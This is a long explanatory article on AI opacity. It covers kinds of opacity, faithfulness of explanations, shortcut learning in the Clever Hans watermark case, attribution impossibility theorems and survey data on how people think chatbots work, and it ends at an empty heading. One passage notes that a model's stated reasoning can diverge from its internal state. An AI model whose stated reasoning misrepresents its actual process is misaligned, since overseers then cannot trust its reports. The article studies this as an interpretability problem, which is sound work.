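# The black box problem in AI: why people misread outputs, and why transparency does not settle what they mean

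## What a black box is and the ways a system can be opaque

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see, but whose inner process the observer doesn't know or doesn't understand. A chatbot is a black box to someone who types in a question and reads the answer, and a lender's scoring formula is a black box to a loan applicant who fills in a form and gets back a refusal. A process is opaque to a person who cannot see it or cannot make sense of it. Both terms describe a relation between a system and a particular person, so the formula that is a black box to the applicant can be clear to the statistician who wrote it.

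The usual response to opacity is transparency, which means making a system's workings, or information about them, available to someone. How much that helps depends on why the person could not follow the process.

### Origins of the term

The name "black box" goes back to wartime electronics. Engineers at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar during the Second World War, housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. By the early 1950s the phrase had reached cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) described the classic form of the problem, in which an engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals, can apply any voltage or shock to the inputs, and has to deduce what is inside.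 Sometimes the problem involved a real box, as when a secret bomb-sight became defective and somebody had to judge, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought a clinician testing a patient with brain damage and a child learning to work a door handle faced the same problem.

An investigator works from what Ashby called a protocol, a record of inputs and outputs in the order they occurred. In one of his examples, a box has fallen from a flying saucer. It hums at 240 cycles a second when left alone, pushing the switch marked K raises the note to 480, and accidentally pressing another button warms the box by 20°C. In a more formal example, he lists seventeen successive states of a box with two input settings and four possible outputs. Whenever a combination of setting and output recurs, the same output follows, so the experimenter can write a small table that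 predicts the box's behaviour. One of the table's eight cells stays empty because that combination never occurred. Ashby concluded that everything an outsider can learn comes from re-coding the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". A regular chatbot user remembers a rough protocol of this kind, but a table made from it would have far more empty cells.

A system can also become a black box because it works well. In *Science in Action*, Bruno Latour describes a researcher named Whittaker who writes software to compare long stretches of DNA. Whittaker does not know whether his fellowship will continue or whether his programs will be any good, but he takes the double-helix shape of DNA and his computer for granted. Both were once hard problems. Latour says that success makes technical work invisible. When a device runs well, people attend only to what goes in and what comes out. Whittaker has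 no reason to look further, even though nobody has hidden anything from him. Plenty of AI use is like this, and whether a user needs to know the process is a separate question.

### How two kinds of AI system produce an output

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a number, usually an estimate of how likely some event is. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. For example, an invented lender uses two facts, missed payments (m) and years in the current job (y). Its model computes z = −2 + 0.8m − 0.3y and turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An applicant with three missed payments and two years in the job has z = −0.2, which gives a 45% chance of default. If the lender turns down everyone above 40%, it refuses this applicant. Anyone with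 a calculator can follow the whole process. Other predictive models combine the results of hundreds of decision trees, or pass the facts through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The network's weights are the strengths of these connections, and there may be far too many of them for a person to read the model as a formula.

A language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, is a very large neural network that predicts text. Software splits the user's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These pass through the network's layers, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "Take the tablets with", "food" might get 55% and "water" 30%. The software picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to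 get the next. A long answer takes thousands of these steps, and the randomness means the same question can get different answers. The weights come from training in two main stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples, and post-training refines it, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

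### Three sources of opacity

People who call an algorithm opaque may mean different things. In 2016 the technology researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and form of machine learning.

Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to picture. COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentencing a man named Eric Loomis referred to risk assessments that put him at a very high risk of reoffending. The company behind COMPAS treated the weighting of its factors as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check how the tool had arrived at its result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that developers of the newest AI models usually limit what they disclose about training data. They have some legitimate reasons, such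 as protecting intellectual property and improving security, but non-disclosure can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, to the public or to an auditor who promises confidentiality. A law, a contract or a voluntary decision by the developer can bring this about without new scientific research.

Disclosure does little for people who cannot understand what a company discloses. Many applicants would not understand even the invented lender's two-line formula, because it contains an exponential. The remedy for this kind of opacity is either teaching or an intermediary, such as an expert witness or a consumer body that employs a statistician.

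Even a statistician may be unable to understand a machine learning model because of its scale and form. Ordinary training selects weights that reduce error, whether or not a person could follow them, and general-purpose models have billions or trillions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that these models represent information across many neurons at once, so researchers struggle to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour. One remedy is to use a simpler model where it does the job well enough. Another is to develop techniques for reading a network's internal states.

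None of these remedies can substitute for another. A developer that publishes all the weights of a language model ends one kind of secrecy, but nearly everyone remains as puzzled as before. A statistics course would not have helped Loomis, because the company had withheld what he needed to study. A single system can also be opaque to the same person for all three reasons, so removing one may produce no visible benefit.

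### What users, deployers and developers can see

How much of a system a person can see also depends on their role. A user, the person who reads or acts on the outputs, sees their input, the output, and any explanation shown on the screen. There can be many parts between the input and the output. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A user who gets a strange answer may have no way to tell which part produced it.

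A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses a system built by others to provide a service or do its work. Examples are a shop that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's language model and a hospital that buys a tool for scoring patients' risk. The hospital tool's users are the doctors who read the scores. Deployers can typically see things that users cannot, such as the standing instructions they wrote for the chatbot and records of many conversations. If they reach the model over the internet through a programming interface, they can send and receive text but cannot see the weights.

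Developers have their models' weights, training data and internal test results. Outsiders gain some of this access when a company releases a model as open-weight, which lets them download the weights and run the model themselves. The release need not include the training data.

### Access and understanding

Even the developer of a model generally does not know why it gave a particular answer. The developer can record every number that passed through the network while it produced a sentence, and can repeat the calculation exactly. This record is a complete description of what happened, but it consists of an enormous amount of arithmetic. It does not by itself show which fact in the question mattered, or whether the model would answer the same way if the wording changed.

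A system can be opaque because people cannot look inside it, or because they do not fully understand what they see there. At a Canadian university's "AI Day" in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups fully understand how modern AI models work. The answer on his slide was that AIs are black boxes and no one fully understands them. James Henry, a part-time researcher who was in the room, objected in his blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that this answer conflates the two kinds of opacity. People who can use a model only through its interface cannot look inside it, but anyone who has the weights can read its internal state layer by layer. Henry compares this to the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons biologists mapped completely in the 1980s and still argue about.

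Henry's conclusion that AI is not a black box depends partly on how he defines the term. He reserves it for systems that people cannot look into, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to the difficulty of tracing how an input leads to an output, which remains even when people can inspect the system. The wider usage fits a user's situation better, since a process that nobody can explain is no more help to the user than one that is kept secret. But Henry's distinction is sound, and it matters in practice because a download can solve a lack of access, while a lack of understanding requires research and may not have a complete solution.

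Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the philosopher Claus Beisbart also writes that computer scientists struggle to understand both why an application gives a certain output for a given input and why some models do so well on unseen data. Progress on one problem need not solve the other. For example, researchers might be able to explain why a model is generally reliable but not why it gave a particular odd answer.

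The developers' own behaviour is further evidence of this. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, reported in September that every leading laboratory now has a team working out what its own models are doing. The team at the AI company Anthropic aims to "discover and understand how large language models work internally". Companies would probably not staff such teams if the people who trained the models already knew, though the teams' existence does not show how much they have yet to find out. Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research told the journalists that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than the makers of traditional software: "Instead, you're sort of growing it." The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, used the term "white box" for a system built to a known plan. A neural network is only partly a white box,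 because its developers choose the number of layers and the training method, but training determines the rest.

### Outputs, processes, explanations and what readers make of them

Here, an explanation is an account of why a system produced an output, given with the output or after it. One common type is feature attribution, which assigns each input a contribution to one prediction. Relative to a typical applicant with one missed payment and five years in the job, the refused loan applicant's extra missed payments add 1.6 to z, and the shorter time in the job adds 0.9. A counterfactual explanation instead names a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. With two missed payments instead of three, the estimate would have been 27% and the lender would have approved the loan.

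Language models can write reasoning text, also called chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. A model produces this text token by token, just as it produces the answer, so the reasoning text is also an output. It may not describe the computation behind the answer, even though it comes first.

A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* helps to separate four things that are easy to confuse. The riddle describes something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A system with reasoning text considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and correctly chose the coffee bean. A system without reasoning text answered "sugar cube" and added that a sugar cube is white but looks dark in coffee or tea. The words "sugar cube" are the output. The process is the computation that made those words more probable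 than others. The remark about coffee or tea has the form of an explanation of that process. The fourth thing is the reader's interpretation of the explanation, which might be that the system pictured a white cube sinking into a cup and chose its answer on that basis. Nothing in the exchange shows that it did. The remark came after the answer, and the model could have generated it to fit that answer.

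Researchers define faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Google DeepMind, in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote, lists among its research targets "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state", which are failures of faithfulness. A faithful explanation can still mislead because the reader has to interpret it. Interpretive uncertainty is the doubt that remains about what an output or a disclosed mechanism means, and it arises even with the invented lender, whose formula is short and public. The feature attribution above is arithmetically exact and gives missed payments the larger share, so an applicant could easily conclude that only the missed payments prevented them from getting the loan. But one more year in the same job would have lowered the estimate to 38% and secured the loan, even with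 all three missed payments still on the record.

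## Why outputs do not show how they were produced, and when that matters

One cell of Ashby's table stayed empty because that combination of setting and output never occurred. Two boxes could match on every other cell and differ on that one, and an experimenter with only the record could not tell them apart. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available observations fit several different processes equally well. It is the main reason people cannot work backwards from an AI system's output to the process that produced it.

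### Three models that fit the same records

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and lends to anyone who gets at least 40. The lender knows each applicant's income score and postcode score, both between 0 and 10. In its past records the two are always equal, so everyone with an income score of 6 also has a postcode score of 6. Three very different models then fit the records equally well.

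| Model | Formula | Income 6, postcode 6 | Income 8, postcode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × income | 60 | 80 |
| B | 10 × postcode | 60 | 20 |
| C | 5 × income + 5 × postcode | 60 | 50 |

No test on past records can separate these models, however many records there are. Testing them on data held back from training, as developers often do, would not help, because the held-back records follow the same pattern. The models give different results only for unusual applicants, such as a well-paid surgeon who still lives in a poor district. With an income score of 8 and a postcode score of 2, the surgeon gets the loan under models A and C but not under model B.

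The table shows only a few of the possibilities. Any model of the form w × income + (10 − w) × postcode gives 10s when both scores equal s, whatever the value of w. For the surgeon, it gives 20 + 6w, which is 80 when w is 10 and 20 when w is 0. A model could also include the squared difference between the two scores, which is zero for every past applicant and 36 for the surgeon. Infinitely many models fit the records, and more records with matching scores would not rule out any of them.

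In real data, two inputs rarely match perfectly and more often differ in a few records. Models that give different outputs only for those records have almost the same accuracy. Researchers call a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Which of these models a developer gets can depend on chance events in training, such as the random numbers a neural network starts from.

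The lender can find out quickly by entering an 8 and a 2 and looking at the score. This works because there are only two inputs and somebody already suspects that they matter separately. The surgeon can't run this kind of test without access to the model. With a photograph, where every pixel is an input, even the developer may not know which combination to try.

### A shortcut in photographs of horses

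*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) documents a real case of this kind. It compares two programs that recognise objects in photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public benchmark. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small patterns of light and dark in an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. The two were almost equally good at ranking pictures of horses above other pictures, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older program.

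The researchers then looked for the parts of each picture that had contributed to the answer. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and works backwards through the program, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer until every pixel has a share. These shares form a heatmap. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older program's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a line of text identifying where the photograph came from.

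About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The organisers had collected the images automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that horse photographs there very often carried a copyright watermark. Researchers used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags. This sort of shortcut is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to count around 1900 but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioners.

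To confirm the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older program no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older program classified the car as a horse. Like the surgeon's application, the edited pictures separate two things that had always gone together.

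These last tests used only inputs and outputs. Anyone could have pasted a tag onto a car years earlier, but nobody thought of it until the heatmap gave them the idea. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that analysing a model from observations alone does not work. That seems too strong, because observations alone confirmed their result. A fairer conclusion is that observation works poorly for people who don't know what to look for.

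The network also used a shortcut. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this blue border as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye and found it only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups. The case shows that nearly equal scores can come from very different processes, and that a model can pass one check for shortcuts and still rely on a shortcut. It involves only one benchmark and two programs that are small by current standards, so it can't show how common shortcuts are.

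### What a published formula leaves open

Suppose the lender uses model B and publishes its formula, 10 × postcode. The surgeon can now work out the refused score of 20, see that income did not affect it, and know which process produced it.

But the surgeon still doesn't know what the postcode score stands for. The lender's analysts may have built it from house prices, which would make it a rough measure of wealth, and people with savings may be better able to repay. If ethnic groups tend to live in different districts, the score may separate applicants by ethnicity almost as well as a direct question would. The score may also reflect the lender's own past interest rates. If the lender used to charge more in some districts, more borrowers there will have defaulted, and a score based on past defaults will count this against their neighbours. All of these could be true at once, and the formula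 would be the same whichever of them were true.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A regulator might accept a measure of wealth but forbid a stand-in for ethnicity, and if the score reflects past interest rates, the lender has reason to reconsider its terms. The formula doesn't show which of these the score measures. To find out, someone has to learn how the analysts built the score, who lives in each district and what terms the lender offered there. Disclosure still helped, because the surgeon or a regulator now knows which records to ask for. The remaining doubt is about what the rule means, which outsiders may find easier to investigate than what the rule is.

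Medical models raise the same difficulty. A doctor might discover that a model treats the entry "cocaine test: negative" as a sign that a patient will be back in hospital soon. That is a true fact about the model, but the doctor still has to work out whether the important fact is the negative result or that a colleague had some reason to order the test.

### How an attribution depends on the comparison

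The credit that a feature attribution gives to an input always depends on what the input is compared with, which researchers call the baseline. Suppose the lender uses model A, which gives the surgeon 80 points. If the baseline is an average applicant, whose income score of 5 earns 50 points, the surgeon's income adds 30 points. If the baseline is a group with an average income score of 9, such as the lender's private bank customers, the same income subtracts 10.

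Both figures are correct, and both describe the same surgeon and the same model. One compares the surgeon with applicants in general, and the other with the bank's richest customers. Neither directly shows what would happen if the surgeon earned more. In model A, each extra point of income adds 10 to the score under either baseline, but a person who reads that their income "subtracted 10" could easily conclude that a higher income would lower their score.

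Correlated inputs cause a further problem. If the lender retrains its model every month on records in which income and postcode always match, it might get model A in March and model B in April. A ranking that is faithful to each month's model must put income first in March and postcode first in April, so it cannot also be stable, which would require the same ranking for equally accurate models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no method can be both faithful and stable in this situation while still ranking every pair of inputs. The core of the proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. A lender could average the two months and declare a tie, which would be stable but would describe neither model.

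### What the Bilodeau theorem proves

Popular attribution methods can fail to answer the question people most want answered, even when there is only one model and everyone knows the baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied questions such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a model's output at all. Their theorem covers every method that is, in their terms, complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it gives to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

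Suppose an applicant has an income score of 6 and the baseline is a single person with an income score of 5. Model A gives the applicant 60 and the baseline person 50, so the applicant's income gets an attribution of +10. Model D gives the same two results, but its output climbs to 70 at an income score of 5.5 and then falls by 20 for every further point of income. Income is the only input that matters, so a complete method has to give it +10 here as well. But if the applicant's income score rises to 6.4, model A gives 64 and model D gives 52, so the applicant needs opposite advice under the two models even though the attributions are identical.

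Bilodeau and colleagues proved that someone can always construct such pairs. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution at all, there is a model that has both. They state the consequence in the language of statistical testing. A user looks at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, for instance that the score rises with income near this applicant or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly rejects it when the other is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

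specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, which add up to 1. A user who always rejects the first hypothesis gets the same total, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. An attribution from a complete and linear method cannot guarantee a higher total.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the case in question and that the baseline includes something outside the range of interest, such as the person with an income score of 5 when the range is 5.5 to 6.5. The second is that the possible models include ones that behave in the relevant way inside the range and take whatever shape is needed outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces. Weighted sums don't, because a straight line can't have a peak like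 model D's. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to models A, B and C if the user knows that the lender's formula is a weighted sum.

The theorem only concerns guarantees that hold for all models of a given type, so it does not prove that every attribution for a neural network is wrong. Training on real data might usually produce models much better behaved than D. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could identify the direction in which to change an input, and which inputs the network was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better on the tables, but no better than guessing on the images. Yet *The Dead Salmons of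 AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that several types of explanation method can produce plausible results even for networks with random weights.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question exactly and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For example, a user might want to know whether a 5% change in any of ten watermark pixels can shift the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. A company can easily run this test on its own model, but an applicant who has only a single refusal letter can't.

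### Whether reliability is enough

The process behind an output is very hard to recover, and Beisbart lists whether anyone needs to know it as an open question in the epistemology of AI. This field, which is not yet established, studies what people can know and understand by means of AI. One of Beisbart's examples suggests that people can do without knowing the process. AlphaFold 2, a deep learning model, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction of the predictions that biologists have been able to compare with data are very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies belief in the model's next prediction.

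Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, turned this intuition into a theory. They wrote about computer simulations but expected much of their argument to apply to other uses of computers. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements that bear on whether to believe the result. In most scientific computing, no human could know them all because there are too many steps to check, so if justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast.

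Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by drawing on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't make another good one likely. Computational reliabilism applies this idea to computer simulations, so people are justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They don't have to follow the steps, but they need grounds for calling the simulation reliable.

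Durán and Formanek describe four such grounds. The first is verification and validation, which check that the program solves the intended equations and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and compare their results. The third is a record of past successes and failures, and the fourth is expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

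*The Allure of Simplicity* summarises the case for reliability in medicine as the assumption that "accuracy trumps explainability". The reasoning it describes is that people should hold machine learning models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because, in theory, this made cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. If an opaque model finds more tumours than one that doctors can interpret, choosing the interpretable one means missing more tumours.

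Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that scientists always risk being wrong when they generalise from observations, even without computers. Someone who insists on full transparency before trusting an AI system may therefore be asking for more certainty than ordinary science provides.

The loan example supports the reliabilists as long as applicants resemble past ones. If income and postcode match, all three models give the same score, and the lender loses nothing by not knowing which one it has. Durán and Formanek's principle is that a process which is reliable in one situation will very probably be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. This principle does not cover the surgeon, because ten thousand correct predictions about people with matching scores do not make the surgeon similar to them.

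Robustness analysis gives reliabilists a good response. A lender that had built models A, B and C would see them agree on every past applicant but give the surgeon 80, 20 and 50. It could then pass the application to a human without knowing which model was right. But this requires building several models, and a lender with only model B would get a score of 20 and no warning. The horse photographs are a harder case because the test pictures carried the same tags as the training pictures, so a model that relied on the tags still did well in the usual validation.

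The comparison with drugs also has a limit. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the drug caused it. A test on old loan records shows only that a model's predictions matched what happened to people like those in the records. The lender could come closer to a trial by lending to a random selection of applicants with different scores and seeing who repaid. This would cost money, but the lender would not need to know how the model works. Reliability can therefore be enough for deciding whether to believe a prediction, if someone has tested the system on cases like the new one.

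Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs more than evidence that the model is accurate. Even if Model B proved right about nearly everyone, the surgeon could still object to losing a loan because of an address.

### Using only models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes using black boxes where the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that designers should make models interpretable from the start, and that explaining black boxes afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practices. Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. Her position has not changed much since. Scallan's August 2026 interview with her, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, includes the phrase "why we don't need black boxes" in its headline.

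Underdetermination gives some reason to doubt the critics' usual reply that readable models are less accurate. If a great many models fit the data about equally well, it is more likely that one of them is short enough to read, and developers who chose that one would lose little or no accuracy. They can find out whether such a model exists for a particular task only by looking for it.

In the loan example, Rudin's approach has a clear advantage over testing. A lender that can read model B knows that anyone with an income of 8 and a postcode of 2 will get 20 points, even before such a person applies. The lender can't tell from the formula whether B is better than A, because both fit the past records equally well. But a lender that can see the difference can use knowledge from outside the records, for instance that people repay loans out of their income, or that the law restricts the use of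 postcodes.

In a well-known medical case, researchers found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The records were accurate. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld it from these patients. Using the model this way would have made new cases different from past ones, so no test on old records would have revealed the danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

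Even so, a rule to use only interpretable models needs an account of what interpretability is, and Beisbart (2022) observes in *Philosophy of science at sea* that this question takes computer scientists into philosophy. Model B is as readable as a model can be, but its readers still don't know what the postcode score represents. Rudin's advice also helps only where a readable alternative exists. A lender can replace a neural network with a short formula, but nobody has a short formula that can replace a chatbot.

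### Different kinds of transparency for different purposes

Humphreys thought that where opacity is unavoidable, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" and improve models by trial and error. The philosopher Kathleen Creel quotes this passage in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* and considers its conclusion premature. Creel accepts that a system's record of success matters, but argues that scientists, programmers and the public are right to want more. One reason is that opacity makes it harder to detect artifacts, which are results caused by a fault in the system. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, computers detect 600 million collisions each second, keep about 100 and discard the rest. A proposal to let neural networks do the sorting alarmed some physicists, because they would be unable to reconstruct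 why a network had discarded a collision.

Creel proposes asking for the kind of transparency that a task requires. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the overall rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware. People can have one of these without the others, so partial transparency may be achievable even where full transparency isn't.

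For the lender's model B, the rule is 10 × postcode. That is enough for a regulator who wants to know whether income counts. But the rule would not show that the code looks up each postcode in a table and assigns a zero when it finds no entry, so it refuses everyone on a newly built street. An engineer would find that by studying the code. If the program had used the surgeon's previous address, both the rule and the code could still be correct. Only a record of that run would show the mistake, which is what the surgeon most needs to know for an appeal.

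This is more useful than a general demand to open the black box, because each person learns what to ask for. A regulator who knows the rule can also work out what it does to people unlike any in the records. Creel's scheme is deliberately narrow, however. It covers opacity that troubles skilled people, not secrecy or the difficulties of users without technical training. It also describes the computation, not the history of the data. Even with the rule, the code and a complete record of the run, the surgeon would still have to ask the lender's analysts how they arrived at a postcode score of 2.

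## What surveys show about how people think chatbots work

A chatbot that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia could have looked the fact up, followed a script or generated the word from learned patterns. Most people still settle on one of these explanations, or at least pick one when surveyed.

### The Searchlight survey

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They published the full dataset, and the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) breaks down the answers. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Only 28% chose the explanation of how chatbots answer that the pollsters counted as correct, that they guess what words should come next from patterns they have learned. Another 45%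 thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply.

Respondents did somewhat better on how AI systems learn to write, with 39% saying that the systems read huge amounts of text and 33% that programmers had written down rules. Since only 28% got the other question right, at least 11% of the sample knew that AI learns from text but chose a wrong account of how it answers. A person could easily hold both beliefs by imagining that the model kept the texts it read and now looks up answers in them. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), which describes a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, includes a card to correct this idea, explaining that the model doesn't store its training texts and can't go back to them to find an answer.

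Regular users of AI did no better than everyone else on the question about how chatbots answer: 27% of them were right and 44% chose the database option. This isn't very surprising, because correct answers are consistent with a database no matter how many a user sees. Some outputs could show users that a chatbot isn't looking up its answers. A database of court cases wouldn't normally contain a case that never happened, and it wouldn't word the same fact differently each time. But users have to notice these things and see why they matter.

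Interviews suggest that many people don't know a chatbot can answer the same question differently even when its sources haven't changed. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in a web browser and asked them how they thought it worked. The students commonly believed that Copilot would give the same response to the same question later, as long as its sources stayed the same.

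### How many people really believe in the database

The four shares in the Searchlight survey add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who said they didn't know, and that group can be large. In an older survey, from May 2023, the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 American adults how large language models such as ChatGPT come up with answers, and told them to select "Not sure" if they didn't know. *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (Sidoti and Vogels, 2023) reports that more than half chose that option.

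| Type of answer | Searchlight, August 2025 | Sidoti and Vogels, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned word patterns (counted as correct) | 28% | 32% |
| Looking something up | 45% (a database) | 9% (an internet search) |
| Prewritten responses | 21% | 4% |
| Another wrong answer | 6% (a human writer) | 3% (reshuffled keywords) |
| Not sure | none reported | 53% |

Wrong answers add up to 72% in one survey and 16% in the other. The comparison is rough because the surveys were two years apart and offered different answer options, and Pew's did not include a database. Still, many of Searchlight's respondents were probably guessing.

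If half of the respondents had no idea and guessed evenly among the three answers that don't involve a hidden human, each of those answers would gain about 17 points. Only about 28% of respondents would then actually believe the database answer, and about 4% the script answer. Unsure people probably don't guess evenly, so these figures only illustrate the size of the problem. The database would still be the most popular answer, but "nearly half of Americans believe" would overstate its support.

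Many respondents were also answering questions about chatbots without ever having used one, including 42% of Searchlight's sample. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 51% said they don't use chatbots, and only 18% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use them. However, the share of adults who have used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in the 2026 survey, according to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), a local station's copy of an ABC News report.

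Pew also asked an open-ended question about which technology first comes to mind when people think of AI. Chatbots were the answer for 29%, robots or science fiction for 8%, images and videos for 7%, and search engines for 3%. Unlike Searchlight's list, an open-ended question doesn't suggest answers. But this one measures what people associate with the term "AI", and someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may still believe it gets its answers from a database. There seems to be no national survey with a comparable question about how chatbots produce answers.

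One possible reason for the database's popularity is that people mostly encounter AI where they look things up. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos (2026) and the research group Epoch AI, 80% of AI users had used an AI service to look up information or get recommendations. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and 77% of American adults see these at least sometimes (Eddy, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 2026). When Pew Research Center asked in February whether people ever read them, 60% said yes and 10% weren't sure (*A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026). Perhaps some of those 10% couldn't tell which part of the page an AI had written.

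### Problems with the answer key

Pew counted "search the internet and summarize what the top results say" as a wrong answer in 2023. That would now be a fair description of many chatbots. The students Seymour and colleagues interviewed mostly pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarises what it finds, which the researchers call "surprisingly close" to the truth. Copilot searches Bing and passes the results to the language model, which uses them to write its answer, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. While it works, Copilot displays messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho".

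A respondent who had seen a message like that had a sensible reason to choose the database option. The option is still wrong as Searchlight worded it, because a chatbot that searches generates new text rather than returning an exact stored answer, and that text can differ from the pages it found. But no option described a system that searches and then generates text, so people who knew about both steps had to leave one out.

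A better question would specify the kind of chatbot. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a tool that shows a model's internal states to non-experts, includes quiz questions of this type. One describes a chatbot that "cannot search the web or use other lookup tools" and gives a correct answer. The choices include looking the answer up in an internal database of facts and generating it from learned patterns. Anyone who picks the database misunderstands how the model itself works. Pollsters would learn much more than the Searchlight figures show if they put this question to a national sample and added a "not sure" option.

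### Crediting a model with too much or too little

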